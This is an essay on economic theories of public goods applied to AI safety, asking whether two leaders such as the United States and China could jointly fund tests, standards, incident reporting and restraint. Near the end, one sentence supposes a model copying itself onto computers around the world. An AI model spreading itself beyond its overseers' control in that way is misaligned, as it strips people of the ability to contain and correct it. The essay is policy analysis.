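# Bilateral leadership in supplying international AI safety public goods

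## What the shared safety goods are and who could supply them

AI safety work aims to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of human control as AI systems become more capable. Some of its benefits reach countries that did not contribute to them. Economists call such benefits public goods and expect markets and governments to supply too little of them. One possible remedy is bilateral leadership, in which two actors supply the good, jointly or in step, before anyone else commits. For AI, the obvious pair is the United States and China, and the other candidate is a pair of leading AI developers.

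Suppose the United States and China share the cost of a test that detects whether an AI model can help a novice build a biological weapon. The test consists of a set of tasks, a procedure for getting the model's best performance on them, and a score above which developers should treat the model as dangerous. Building it takes biologists, machine learning specialists and many trial runs. Once the two governments publish the test, a regulator in Brazil or a startup in France can download it and run it, paying only for the computing time.

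A hypothetical example shows when the two leaders would pay for the test. If it costs 100 units and is worth 60 to each leader and 5 to each of forty other countries, its total value is 320. Neither leader will build it alone, since that means spending 100 to gain 60, and the smaller countries would each gain far less. If the two leaders split the bill, each pays 50 and ends up 10 ahead, even though the other forty countries pay nothing. Theorists call a group "privileged" when one member gains enough to pay for everybody, and a "k-group" when a small set of members does. If the test were worth only 45 to each leader, each would lose 5 by splitting the bill, so the deal would collapse even though the test would still be worth 290 to the world.

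### Four kinds of goods

A public good is non-excludable and non-rival. A good is non-excludable if its suppliers cannot keep non-payers from benefiting, or can do so only at prohibitive cost. It is non-rival if one party's use leaves no less for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry uses national defense as its standard example. Sally's protection does not reduce Bob's, and she could not stop him from benefiting from it.

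Combining the two properties gives four kinds of goods. The everyday examples below come from that entry and from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 paper by Blomquist, Siegel and other researchers in Britain, China and elsewhere. The AI examples are illustrations.

| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Private good: food, an oil reserve. In AI: advanced chips, a safety researcher's working hours | Common-pool good: ocean fish stocks. In AI: the time of volunteers who repair flaws that AI tools find in free software |
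| Non-rival | Club good: satellite networks. In AI: a database of safety incidents that only members can read | Public good: a stable climate, national defense. In AI: a published safety test, a low risk of AI catastrophe |

Whether a good is public doesn't depend on who owns it or pays for it. A company supplies a public good when it publishes a safety method, whereas the chips a ministry buys for its own laboratory are a private good.

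Free riding means enjoying a good that others pay for while contributing little or nothing. Free riders need not be acting in bad faith. In the example, each of the forty countries does best by waiting for others to supply the test, and a finance minister who volunteered money would have to justify the decision. Blomquist and colleagues describe the same problem among companies. A developer bears the whole cost of a safety measure but captures only part of the benefit, so the industry invests too little in safety.

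If the two leaders limited the test to countries that paid a membership fee of 3 units, and all forty countries joined, they would collect 120 units and cover the whole cost. They would then build the test even if each leader valued it at only 45. This is the usual case for club goods. For safety, however, exclusion has a drawback, because a country that declines to pay may release untested models that endanger other countries too.

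### The outcome and the means

"AI safety" can mean both an outcome, a low risk of AI catastrophe, and the means of achieving it, such as research, tests, standards, warnings about incidents, and restraint, which includes pacing (slowing or pausing capability development so that safety work can catch up). Using one term for both causes much of the confusion about whether AI safety is a public good. The outcome is inherently non-excludable, because if the risk of a catastrophe that would reach every country falls, it falls even for countries that did nothing. Most of the means are non-excludable only if somebody decides to make them so, and the two governments in the example could have kept their test secret.

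Blomquist and colleagues also distinguish the benefits of safety, which may be global and open to all, from the tools that produce them, which may remain excludable or rival. They explain that a government might withhold a tool because sharing it could help a competitor. Better interpretability (methods for working out what happens inside a model), for example, could improve oversight but also help engineers build more capable systems.

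Some means don't have that drawback. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international exchange among scientists, compares AI to aircraft manufacturing, where Boeing and Airbus compete for every sale but still share safety information because some safety advances give little competitive edge. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international research project that would publish its safety findings for everyone and license commercially valuable inventions cheaply to member states, as a reason to join. The licensed inventions, a club good, would help pay for the published findings, a public good. Some means are much easier for a supplier to withhold than others.

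Unlike the other safety goods, restraint can't be downloaded or licensed, and it may lose its value if other countries don't take part, whereas a published test stays useful even if others contribute nothing. If the two leaders stop training a dangerous class of model, every other country enjoys the lower risk while the pause lasts, but a third country with enough chips can end the benefit by training such a model itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point about nanotechnology in *Existential Risks* (2002). He doubted that outlawing a destructive technology in most countries would make anyone much safer if a few less scrupulous ones continued to develop it.

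Publishing a safety test makes people safer only if developers run it and act on the results. Countries and companies without the staff to do so get less from the free test than the definition of a public good suggests, and Blomquist and colleagues note that the relevant expertise remains in a few institutions and regions. A country with no frontier developers of its own gets most of the benefit from how the leading countries use the test at home. If two governments funded and published a test but exempted their own companies from it, they would provide very little of the safety it was meant to produce.

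### How AI safety came to be called a global public good

The idea predates the current AI industry. Bostrom called the reduction of existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or its long-term potential) a global public good in that same 2002 paper, which treated superintelligent AI as one danger among many. He wanted an institution through which all people would share the cost fairly. If that proved impossible, he thought the world should still try to find an arrangement that reduced risk by roughly the right amount. Supply by two powers would be a second-best arrangement of this kind.

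Writers on AI governance applied the term "public good" to AI systems in 2023. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to manage AI training data, makes the textbook argument that people benefit from the safe operation of a system without paying for it, and that any number of people can benefit. On that account, developers have an incentive to leave the collection of safety-enhancing data to others and spend their time winning customers. How much a careful developer loses, however, depends on how customers respond to safety. If they will pay more for a safer product, the firm captures part of the benefit, and that part is no longer a public good.

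At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, a group of Chinese government and academic institutions released a report on AI safety as a global public good. According to Blomquist and colleagues, the report describes the shared resource as the capacity to govern AI, with safety as one component alongside reliability and fairness.

The best-known statement came two months later, from a meeting of Western and Chinese scientists in Venice on September 6–8, 2024, the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, and Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University, also took part, according to the organizers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness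 to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024).

In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the scientists reasoned from the reach of the danger. Loss of control over advanced AI, or malicious use of it, could be catastrophic for all of humanity, so states should recognize AI safety as a global public good. They asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation, separate from the contest over AI capabilities, and they made three proposals:

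- National safety authorities would agree on emergency preparedness, including the registration of models, incident reporting and plans for a severe incident.
- Developers would have to present a high-confidence safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, before deploying any model above set capability thresholds. Independent auditors would check it.
- Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for independent research on safety and on verification, meaning techniques that let one state check what a developer or another state has declared.

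The third proposal is expensive. In one copy of the text, the research funds should grow to a "significant fraction" of world spending on AI research and development. In the version in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in *Noema*, the target is one third.

Under the first proposal, states could enforce common standards by making access to their markets conditional on compliance. A country benefits from a lower risk of catastrophe whether or not it contributes, so it has an incentive to free ride. If two large economies closed their markets to companies from countries that didn't comply, those countries would have a reason to contribute.

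The Venice statement is limited evidence about supply, because its signatories were scientists and policy experts and no government took on an obligation. Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) records that the signatories presented the text to policymakers, including the former Irish president Mary Robinson. Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference in writing policy, but Zhang was one of the meeting's conveners. The statement does establish that prominent scientists on both sides of the rivalry accept the same description of the problem, which is a precondition for sharing the cost of addressing it.

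Chinese leaders have used a similar phrase with a different meaning. At the 2025 World AI Conference, Premier Li Qiang said that AI should be an international public good, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on AI safety in China. Li was talking about access to the technology and support for capacity building in developing countries. That goal can conflict with lowering the risk of catastrophe, because spreading AI widely may mean releasing powerful models to everyone, including some that may need to be held back for safety.

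### Why two, and which two

The case for two suppliers starts from the fact that the handful of companies building frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, are nearly all in the United States or China. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. Blomquist and colleagues consider whether a country with advanced AI but no part in the rivalry could act as a "safety entrepreneur" instead, but they point out that the states with the most advanced capabilities are the ones competing with each other.

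This concentration matters more for some means of improving safety than for others. A mid-sized country with good scientists and access to models can supply research and tests without having a frontier company at home. But only those at the frontier can help by slowing development, and a pause by the two leaders gains time only in proportion to their lead over whoever comes third. The argument that it has to be these two is therefore strongest for slowing development and fairly weak for publishing research.

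Concentration also raises an objection to the term "public good." If a few developers in two countries create most of the danger, a safety measure looks less like a gift to the world and more like a factory cleaning up its own smoke. Blomquist and colleagues worry that talk of a global public good spreads responsibility over everyone and so weakens the claim on those best placed to act. The objection has force as a matter of fairness, since it is odd to call Brazil a free rider on protection from other countries' models. But the incentive problem remains, because the factory still pays for the whole filter and gets only part of the benefit.

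Two governments and two companies have different tools for dealing with that problem. Governments can turn a bargain into law, bind companies that never agreed to it, and pay for it with taxes. But they have no court above them, so each has to find its own way to check that the other has kept its word. Two companies can sign a contract that a court will enforce, and they already have the models, engineers and test results. But they cannot bind a third developer, and with at least three American companies at or near the frontier, any pair leaves out a close rival.

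Competition law also constrains firms. In the United States, the European Union and China, it restricts agreements between rivals, especially agreements to limit output. Two developers can publish a joint test with little antitrust risk, but an agreement to delay their next models for six months looks a lot like limiting output, whatever their motive, and they would be wise to get a government's approval first.

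Companies also have to make a profit, and harm to customers, who can leave, affects profits much more reliably than harm to strangers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of fake intimate images, where the harm falls on the victims and not on the developer. The incentive to prevent harm weakens further when the damage is slow, widely spread or hard to trace. A government has broader reasons to care about such victims, at least those who are its own citizens. But it has more reason to hesitate over safety measures that slow its own industry if it believes that other countries are not taking comparable steps.

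The biological-weapons test raises three empirical questions. The first is whether two rivals who distrust each other can agree to split the cost, when each may care about the other's gains as well as its own. The second is whether followers, the states and developers that decide after seeing what the two have done, will adopt the test and add to it, or do less because the leaders have already acted. The third is how non-excludability affects the leaders' choices. Because they cannot charge for a lower risk of catastrophe, they must either value it enough to pay for everyone or find something else they can withhold, such as market access.

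## Collective action theory on supply by two powers

Economists and political scientists have argued about how many powerful actors it takes to supply a public good since Mancur Olson, an American economist, published *The Logic of Collective Action* in 1965. Olson compared the cost of a good with the share of the benefit that reaches each member of a group. A member who gets a tenth of the benefit will buy the good alone only if the total benefit exceeds ten times the cost, while a member who gets half will buy it if the total exceeds twice the cost. A group with one or two big beneficiaries is therefore more likely to supply the good than a group of the same size whose members all gain equally.

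Olson's privileged group is the easy case, because one member gains enough to supply the good alone. In a large group of small members, no single contribution makes a visible difference, and Olson expected no supply without coercion or some private reward for contributors. An intermediate group has no member who gains enough to supply the good alone, but it is small enough for members to notice whether the others are contributing. Olson thought such a group might or might not get the good, and would never get it without some coordination. The United States and China are in this position in the example of the biological-weapons test.

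Olson's argument assumes that members know what the good costs and what it is worth to them, and that they care about nothing else. It implies that large members pay more than their share, which Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small. Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, also inferred from Olson that large actors have stronger incentives to organize the supply of a good, as well as to pay for it.

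### One stabilizer or several

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger applied Olson's idea to the Great Depression. In *The World in Depression* (1973), he argued that the slump went so deep because Britain could no longer stabilize the world economy by lending in a crisis and keeping its market open, and the United States was unwilling to. He concluded that the world economy needs "one stabilizer" (quoted in Stone, Slantchev and London, *Choosing How to Cooperate*, 2008). This assumes that economic stability is a public good that several states will fail to supply together, because each can leave the job to another.

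Keohane later named this view hegemonic stability theory, a hegemon being a single dominant state. According to Cohen (2008), in *International Political Economy*, the theory was a leading topic in the field in the United States for two decades and then faded. Its factual basis was always thin: Stone and colleagues trace it to two cases, late Victorian Britain and the mid-twentieth-century United States, and report that later tests on trade gave mixed results. Keohane complained that the theory could not explain why international arrangements often outlast the balance of power that produced them. It also covered only the supply of such arrangements and did not explain why states want them more at some times than at others.

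Snidal (1985) made the most damaging criticism of the theory in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*. Snidal distinguished two versions of it. In the benevolent version, the hegemon pays and tolerates free riders. In the coercive version, it makes other states pay, much as a government collects taxes. Both versions assume that the issues at stake are public goods and that states cannot act collectively. Snidal thought the second assumption was probably false. When the largest state no longer gains enough to pay alone, a small group of states may have reason to pay together. Snidal used simple models to show that the result could be better for the world as a whole, and more fairly distributed, than supply by a hegemon at the height of its power.

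A k-group has just enough members for them to come out ahead by supplying a good even if nobody else contributes. The economist Thomas Schelling used k for this minimum number of contributors. In an example where k is two, a good costs 100 and is worth 60 to state A, 55 to state B and 5 to each of ten other states. Neither A nor B will pay the full cost, since A would lose 40 and B would lose 45. If A pays x and B pays the rest, A gains 60 − x and B gains x − 45, so both come out ahead if A pays between 45 and 60. Together they gain 15, while the ten other states pay nothing and gain 50 in total.

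Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, accepted Snidal's conclusion but thought his argument for it was ill-founded, and offered a different model. In their model, the leader's decline can benefit small states and, more surprisingly, the leader itself. For example, if the good had earlier been worth 105 to A and 10 to B, A would have paid the whole cost of 100 and kept 5. After A's stake falls to 60 and B's rises to 55, the two can split the cost so that each keeps 7.5, which leaves A better off because it no longer pays the full cost.

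### Why one supplier might still be better

Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, defended the older hegemonic stability theory against critics who attacked its assumptions that a hegemon wants free trade, that free trade is a public good, and that supplying it requires a privileged group. Gowa replied that these assumptions, even if too strong, represent real barriers to cooperation, because each state's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do and states have private information.

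Both problems appear as soon as A and B start to bargain. Each has a reason to understate what the good is worth, because whoever seems less interested pays less. Suppose A claims that the good is worth 52 to it, and B claims 47. The stated values add up to 99, so the negotiators conclude that the project isn't worth its cost of 100, although the true values add up to 115. A single state that valued the good at 120 would have no partner to bluff or wait for. This is the best argument for one supplier over two, and it isn't specific to trade.

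Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, explains why bargaining may take a long time. States have to agree on a particular deal before they can enforce it. The prospect of a long future together makes a deal easier to enforce, because a state that cheats loses many years of benefits. But it also gives states more reason to hold out for better terms, because the terms will apply for all those years. If A and B expect to renew a safety program every year for twenty years, an extra 5 units a year is worth holding out for, and there is no program while they hold out. Fearon suggests that this account fits the early Cold War arms competition better than earlier theories of cooperation do.

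None of this restores Kindleberger's claim that there must be only one stabilizer. Bailin (2000), in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, proposes that a few great powers can fill that role together because they collectively have a hegemon's capabilities and worldwide interests. Bailin adds that they also need an institution that shapes their behavior. For A and B, such an institution might be a cost-sharing formula agreed in advance, or auditors whom both trust to estimate the benefits.

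### Why the pair holds and nobody joins

The ten small states in the example benefit anyway, so perhaps B could walk away too. Economists who study environmental treaties have worked out when an agreement is self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The best-known paper is Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), and Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco published closely related work in 1993.

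A simplified version of these models has twelve identical states, each of which makes either one contribution or none. Every contribution gives every state a benefit of b and costs the contributor c, so a state's payoff is b times the total number of contributions, minus c if it contributes. Let b be 3 and c be 5.

| States contributing | Payoff to each contributor | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
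| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 |
| 12 | 31 | – |

States first decide whether to join an agreement, and the members then do whatever is best for them as a group. A lone member would lose 2 by contributing, so it contributes nothing. Two members gain 1 each by contributing, so they both do. Neither leaves, because the other would then stop contributing and the one that left would get 0 instead of 1. A third state would get 4 by joining and 6 by staying outside, so it stays out. A coalition of three would shrink because any member could leave and get 6 while the other two kept contributing.

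In general, the size of the stable coalition is c/b, rounded up to a whole number. Here c/b is about 1.67, so the coalition has two members. In this theory, a pair supplies the good only when a contribution costs more than the contributor's own benefit from it, but no more than twice that benefit. If it costs less than the contributor's own benefit, each state contributes alone. If c rises to 10, the stable coalition has four members.

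The pair achieves little, since the twelve states together gain 62 when two contribute and 372 when all do. Barrett's richer model, in which countries choose how far to cut pollution, led to the similarly gloomy conclusion that a self-enforcing treaty can keep many members only when full cooperation would add little to what countries would do without it. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational Public Goods*, argue more generally that treaties, alliances and other international institutions meant to provide public goods tend to settle where each member is doing the best it can for itself and too little is provided overall. They cite research that found this behavior even among NATO members.

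The theory also does not guarantee that the pair forms. A state gains nothing by joining alone, so an outcome in which no state joins is also stable, and two states have to join together to change it. Each state would also rather stay outside the pair, with a payoff of 6, than be in it, with a payoff of 1. If the states are identical, there is no basis for choosing which two should go first. This is less of a problem in AI, because the United States and China have most of the frontier developers and probably the most to gain from an agreement between them.

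The threat that keeps both partners contributing can also fail. Suppose one partner comes to value each contribution at 6 instead of 3. It will now contribute even if it is alone, since 6 is more than the cost of 5. The other partner can then leave and get 3 without contributing, instead of the 1 it got as a member. A government that announces it will fund safety research whatever its rival does may well be right to do so, but it gives up the threat that would have kept its rival contributing.

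The two leaders could pay others to join. When a third state contributes, each leader gains 3, while the newcomer loses 2 compared with staying outside. If each leader pays the newcomer 1.5, the leaders end up with 2.5 each, up from 1, and the newcomer gets 7 instead of the 6 it would get outside. Carraro and Siniscalco showed that payments like these can enlarge a coalition, provided that the original members commit themselves to staying. Without that commitment, a leader would be tempted to leave and get 6 while the others kept contributing. Paying others to join therefore requires more trust between the two leaders than the basic agreement does.

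### Rivals who count each other's gains

The analysis so far assumes that each state cares only about its own costs and benefits. Realists, the international relations scholars who put the struggle for power and security first, think this assumption is wrong when the partners are rivals. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that theorists of cooperation had misunderstood what realists mean by anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. Anarchy makes cheating hard to punish, but it also leaves each state responsible for its own survival. A state may therefore refuse a deal that would benefit it because its partner would gain more and could turn the difference into military or bargaining power.

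Grieco wrote a state's payoff as U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k (different from Schelling's k) measures how much the state cares about the difference. When k is 1, a state accepts a deal only if its own gain is at least half its partner's. The table applies this test to A and B by subtracting half the rival's net gain from each one's own.

| A pays | A's net gain | B's net gain | A's gain minus half of B's | B's gain minus half of A's |
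|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 15 | 0 | 15 | −7.5 |
| 50 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 52.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 55 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 60 | 0 | 15 | −7.5 | 15 |

The workable range for A's payment has shrunk from 45–60 to 50–55. An even split of the bill, which most negotiators would propose first, is now at the bottom of that range, and B would refuse it if it became slightly more worried about A's gains. The range disappears only when each side minds a unit of its rival's gain as much as it values a unit of its own. Until then, a payment of 52.5 always works because it gives both sides the same net gain.

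Gowa notes that states could in principle reach an agreement that benefits both and leaves the balance of power between them unchanged. But they would have to know each other's valuations and agree on a common scale for measuring gains, which Gowa thought unlikely in practice. The incentive to understate the good's value, already a problem when the range was 15 units wide, is a greater danger when it is only 5.

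Having only two actors is best for avoiding free riding, but it also makes rivalry the greatest obstacle. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) accepts that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but finds that it matters much less when there are more than two competitors. For example, if each state subtracts its rivals' average gain from its own, a deal that gives 10 to each of two states leaves both with nothing when they are the only two. If there are four states and the deal gives 10 to two of them, each member's three rivals gain about 3.3 on average, so the member is 6.7 ahead. Refusing the deal would only let another pair make it.

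Adding competitors helps much less if the good is public, because outsiders gain too. In the participation game, each member of the pair nets 1 while each outsider gets 6, so a pair surrounded by rivals would fall behind them by supplying the good. This may not matter much for the United States and China, since neither regards an outsider such as Brazil as a rival. It is a serious problem for two AI developers, because their closest competitor may be a third developer that stayed out.

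Theorists have not settled how strongly states weigh relative gains. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, draws on the work of Robert Powell to argue that the debate confuses causes with effects. In Powell's account, a state's concern for relative gains results from its security situation and grows when a rival could use its gains to attack. If so, the concern should vary across safety goods. A shared test for biological-weapons risk gives neither side much to use against the other, but shared interpretability research might, because it can help in building stronger models.

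The post goes further and argues that all gains are relative, because a better share for one side is always a worse share for the other. That is true of how A and B split their 15 units, but both can still gain from making a deal instead of having none.

### Repeated dealings and the size of the leader

Because states deal with each other repeatedly, they can punish free riders. Stone and colleagues built a model that combines Olson's public goods with this repetition, with one leading state and smaller states of various sizes. In each period, the leader names a coalition and demands a level of effort, a, from every member, including itself. A state of size w that exerts this effort produces w·a^β units of the good at a cost of a^γ, where β is less than 1 and γ is more than 1. A larger state therefore produces more with the same effort, at the same cost.

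Because nobody can exclude a free rider from the public good, the members can punish one only by halting production for everyone. If a member shirks, they all stop for a set number of periods and then resume. This deters shirking only if each member would lose more from the stoppage than it would save by shirking. The leader must also prefer a temporary stoppage to continuing without the shirker, or the threat is not credible.

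These conditions create a trade-off between broad and deep cooperation, in which a leader can have many states making modest efforts or fewer states making large ones. When the leader demands more effort, the burden rises equally for all members, but a small state's own effort adds little to the good it enjoys, so the smallest members drop out first.

In the model, participation also generally rises as the largest state weakens, which contradicts hegemonic stability theory. A very large leader demands more effort and gains so much from its own production that it can't credibly threaten to stop, so small states free ride. Stone and colleagues checked this with simulations, drawing 2,000 random sets of states for each of 25 types of international system and varying the leader's size. In systems with many small states, the combined size of the contributing coalition fell from 0.88 to 0.64 as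 the leader grew from the smallest size tested to the largest, while the effort demanded rose from 1.80 to 2.86. In systems with fewer and larger states, the coalition shrank less, from 1.25 to 1.09.

One of Stone and colleagues' numerical examples is close to the case of two powers. The leader has a size of 0.86, the next state 0.85, and the other four 0.75, 0.25, 0.17 and 0.02. If only the top two contribute, they produce 3.99 units of the good. Adding the third state raises output to 18.37, because members will accept much higher demands when more states match their effort. The leader does best when all but the smallest state contribute and output reaches 25.12. Admitting the smallest state would force the leader to lower its demand, and output would fall. The exact figures depend heavily on the curves they chose, but the example suggests that two leaders should recruit a third large contributor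 before recruiting small ones.

The leader has two other ways to deal with free riders. If excluding them is easy enough, it will do so, and every state then contributes because non-members get nothing. If exclusion is impossible or too difficult, the leader can fund an institution that detects violations sooner. Stone and colleagues model this by letting states react every period instead of every other period. Faster detection makes free riding less attractive, so the coalition broadens and its members make more effort. In AI, an agency that could verify a pause in training within weeks would serve the same purpose. Larger leaders are more willing to fund such institutions because they suffer more from free riding.

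The post-1945 period fits this model poorly, because the United States was then at its most dominant but built inclusive institutions instead of exclusive ones. Stone and colleagues attribute this to rivalry with the Soviet Union, which made excluding allies too dangerous. That explanation is plausible, but it comes from outside the model.

Two assumptions in Stone and colleagues' model matter a great deal for a pair of AI powers. The model has only one leader, so it does not cover two states that both want to set the terms, and it requires all members to exert the same effort. Stone and colleagues acknowledge that if the leader could set a separate quota for each country, the best arrangement would include everyone. They ruled this out because real treaties usually apply general rules, but Washington and Beijing could negotiate terms that apply only to themselves.

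### What the models take as given

Repeated games also have many possible outcomes. Stone and colleagues note that their game has infinitely many equilibria that are better than no cooperation, and that they picked the ones they found realistic. A model like this can show that joint supply is possible and under what conditions it would last, but not that two particular governments will arrive at it.

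The values of b and c are also inputs, and there is no agreed estimate of either for AI safety. A government that thinks a loss of control over AI is very unlikely will put b close to zero and contribute nothing, while one that thinks it likely may be willing to supply the good alone. The theory is consistent with both outcomes, so predicting which will occur requires knowing what the governments believe. Those beliefs can change within months, after an accident or an election, but the payoffs in the participation game are fixed.

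The arithmetic also holds only if contributions add up. They don't for weakest-link goods, whose level depends on the smallest contribution, or for best-shot goods, whose level depends on the largest. It also leaves out the technological race between the leaders, in which one side's restraint can change the other's chance of winning, and mostly leaves out what followers learn from seeing someone else move first.

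Keohane used this kind of reasoning to explain general tendencies in how international arrangements form and decay, and warned that it would not accurately predict every actor's decisions. Across dozens of trade or environmental agreements, errors about individual states may average out. But there is only one pair of leading AI powers, so a theory that is right about most pairs could still be wrong about this one.

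## How excludability differs from one safety good to another

How much two leaders can do for everyone else depends partly on how their efforts combine with those of others. Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, distinguishes global public goods that depend on the combined efforts of all countries, on the country that contributes least, or on the best single effort. The economist Jack Hirshleifer modeled the last two cases in 1983, calling them "weakest link" and "best shot".

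Suppose two leaders make safety efforts of 9 and 8, and a third country makes an effort of 3. The table shows the resulting level of safety under each aggregation rule.

| Aggregation rule | Efforts of 9, 8 and 3 | Each leader adds 1 | Only the third country adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 20 | 22 | 21 |
| Minimum (weakest link) | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Maximum (best shot) | 9 | 10 | 9 |

Cutting greenhouse gases depends on the sum of all countries' efforts, because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Eradicating a disease depends on the minimum effort among countries, because one country where the virus survives can reinfect the rest. Discovering how to make a polio vaccine depends on the maximum effort, because one successful laboratory is enough for the whole world.

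Under the maximum rule, two leaders who work separately waste whatever the weaker one contributes. If they combined all 17 of their original units in one project without loss, the result would rise from 9 to 17. Few real goods are this extreme. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes 2007) also models "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods, which lie between these extremes and the simple sum. Safety research is probably a better-shot good, because a second laboratory can catch the first one's mistakes.

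Free riding should be least common with weakest-link goods and most common with best-shot goods, and Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed this in the laboratory. This can be consistent with Barrett's view that many best-shot goods are relatively easy to supply, because even if every other country free rides, the good still gets made if one country wants it enough. With a weakest-link good, a country that does less than the others lowers its own safety too, so it has little to gain by shirking. But a single country that lacks the resources to do its part, or doesn't think the danger is real, limits everyone else's safety.

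### Five safety goods

Blomquist and colleagues, whose paper appeared in March 2025, divide the public goods in AI safety into three layers:

- The technical layer consists of safe, reliable systems and the tests and protocols that help produce them. They compare it to clean air, except that people have to build and maintain it.
- The knowledge layer covers scientific understanding and the ability to govern AI. Like medical knowledge, it becomes more valuable as more people take part. They leave open whether it is a public good in its own right or a tool for producing safety.
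- The institutional layer includes governance frameworks and procedures for responding to incidents. Any country can copy these, but the experts needed to run them are scarce, so that expertise can be rival and, for a time, excludable.

They also match the aggregation rules to different kinds of safety work. Common standards need a combined effort, since developers might otherwise move to countries with looser rules. Basic monitoring is a weakest-link good, needed wherever anyone develops or deploys AI. A breakthrough in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification) would be a best-shot good.

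The leaders' bargaining power depends on what they can withhold, so the next table sorts five goods by excludability rather than by the layers that make them up.

| Good | Aggregation rule | Can suppliers exclude others? | Are two suppliers enough? | Could withholding it induce others to join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety research and tests | Best shot | Only before publication | Yes | Hardly |
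| Technical standards | Sum, with a threshold for adoption | Not from the text, but from markets that require it | To write them and perhaps to start adoption | Yes, through market access |
| Incident warnings | Sum for routine reports, weakest link in an emergency | Yes | No | Yes for routine reports, but dangerous for urgent ones |
| Defensive access to powerful models | Best shot for the model, close to weakest link for the resulting security | Yes, until others have a comparable model | Yes, to provide access | Yes |
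| Restraint | Weakest link among those able to build the system | No | Only while no third party can build it | No |

Safety research comes closest to the textbook best-shot good. AI Impacts (2016), a group that studies the future of AI, compared the technical problem of controlling a superintelligent system to defending the Earth against an asteroid. It expected that some government would seriously attempt to solve the problem if there were no race to build such systems. Private organizations can also supply this kind of good. According to Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), a private American foundation funded the research behind both polio vaccines. Threatening to keep safety research secret would be a poor way to recruit contributors, because outsiders get much of the benefit when the leading developers apply the findings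 to their own models.

However, the suppliers choose which problems to work on. The same chapter cites an estimate that in 2000 only 10% of health research funds went to the 90% of the disease burden that affects the world's poorest people. Two AI leaders might similarly test their models thoroughly in English and Chinese but hardly at all in Swahili. Publication also doesn't ensure use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that developing better tools does little by itself to spread good practice, and that some kinds of incidents may persist even though established techniques could prevent them.

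Technical standards gain value as more countries adopt them. Barrett's fuller classification, which AI Impacts reproduces, classes them separately as coordination goods. Enforcement is normally not a problem for these goods, although participation has to pass a threshold. For example, governments tried for decades to limit the oil that tankers released at sea, but they could not monitor the discharges. In the 1970s they agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water, which an inspector could easily check. Ports could turn away ships without them, and each port that did so gave shipowners another reason to switch. By late 2003, the countries in the agreement accounted for almost 97% of the world's tonnage.

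The American and Chinese markets may be big enough to start a similar process for AI if the two countries back the same standard. But they might end up with different standards, as Europe and North America did for television. Barrett explains that a country can sometimes profit more from a separate standard, which has a smaller market but less competition.

Standards also differ in how much they cost to adopt. A common definition of an AI incident costs little, so countries mostly need to agree on one. A standard that requires six months of testing before release is expensive, and each developer would prefer that its rivals comply while it doesn't. Such a standard needs broad participation and continuing enforcement, so it fits Blomquist and colleagues' description better than Barrett's.

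The value of routine incident reporting is the sum of every country's reports, since each one adds to what developers can learn. In an emergency, one country's failure to report may matter more than all the reports from other countries. The chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods describes how Chinese authorities kept the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a respiratory disease, secret while it spread abroad. This broke no international rule, because the regulations at the time required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. A channel between Washington and Beijing for reporting AI incidents would cover a large share of frontier developers, but neither government could report an accident in a third country if it didn't know about it.

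Countries might join a reporting system to see other members' reports, especially if they had to submit their own in return. But withholding urgent warnings from non-members would be reckless. For example, a model that has started copying itself onto computers around the world would have more computers to run on if non-members weren't warned.

Defensive access means letting hospitals, power companies and software maintainers use a powerful model to find and repair security flaws before attackers can exploit them. Access is excludable because a developer can easily refuse it, and partly rival because computing time is limited. One strong model may be enough to find a flaw, but attackers look for computers whose owners haven't repaired it. Of the five goods, this is probably the most useful inducement, since a government that wants protection for its banks might accept safety rules in exchange.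 The inducement lasts only until someone releases a comparable open-weight model. Excluding a country also puts others at risk, because attackers can take over its computers and use them to attack everyone else.

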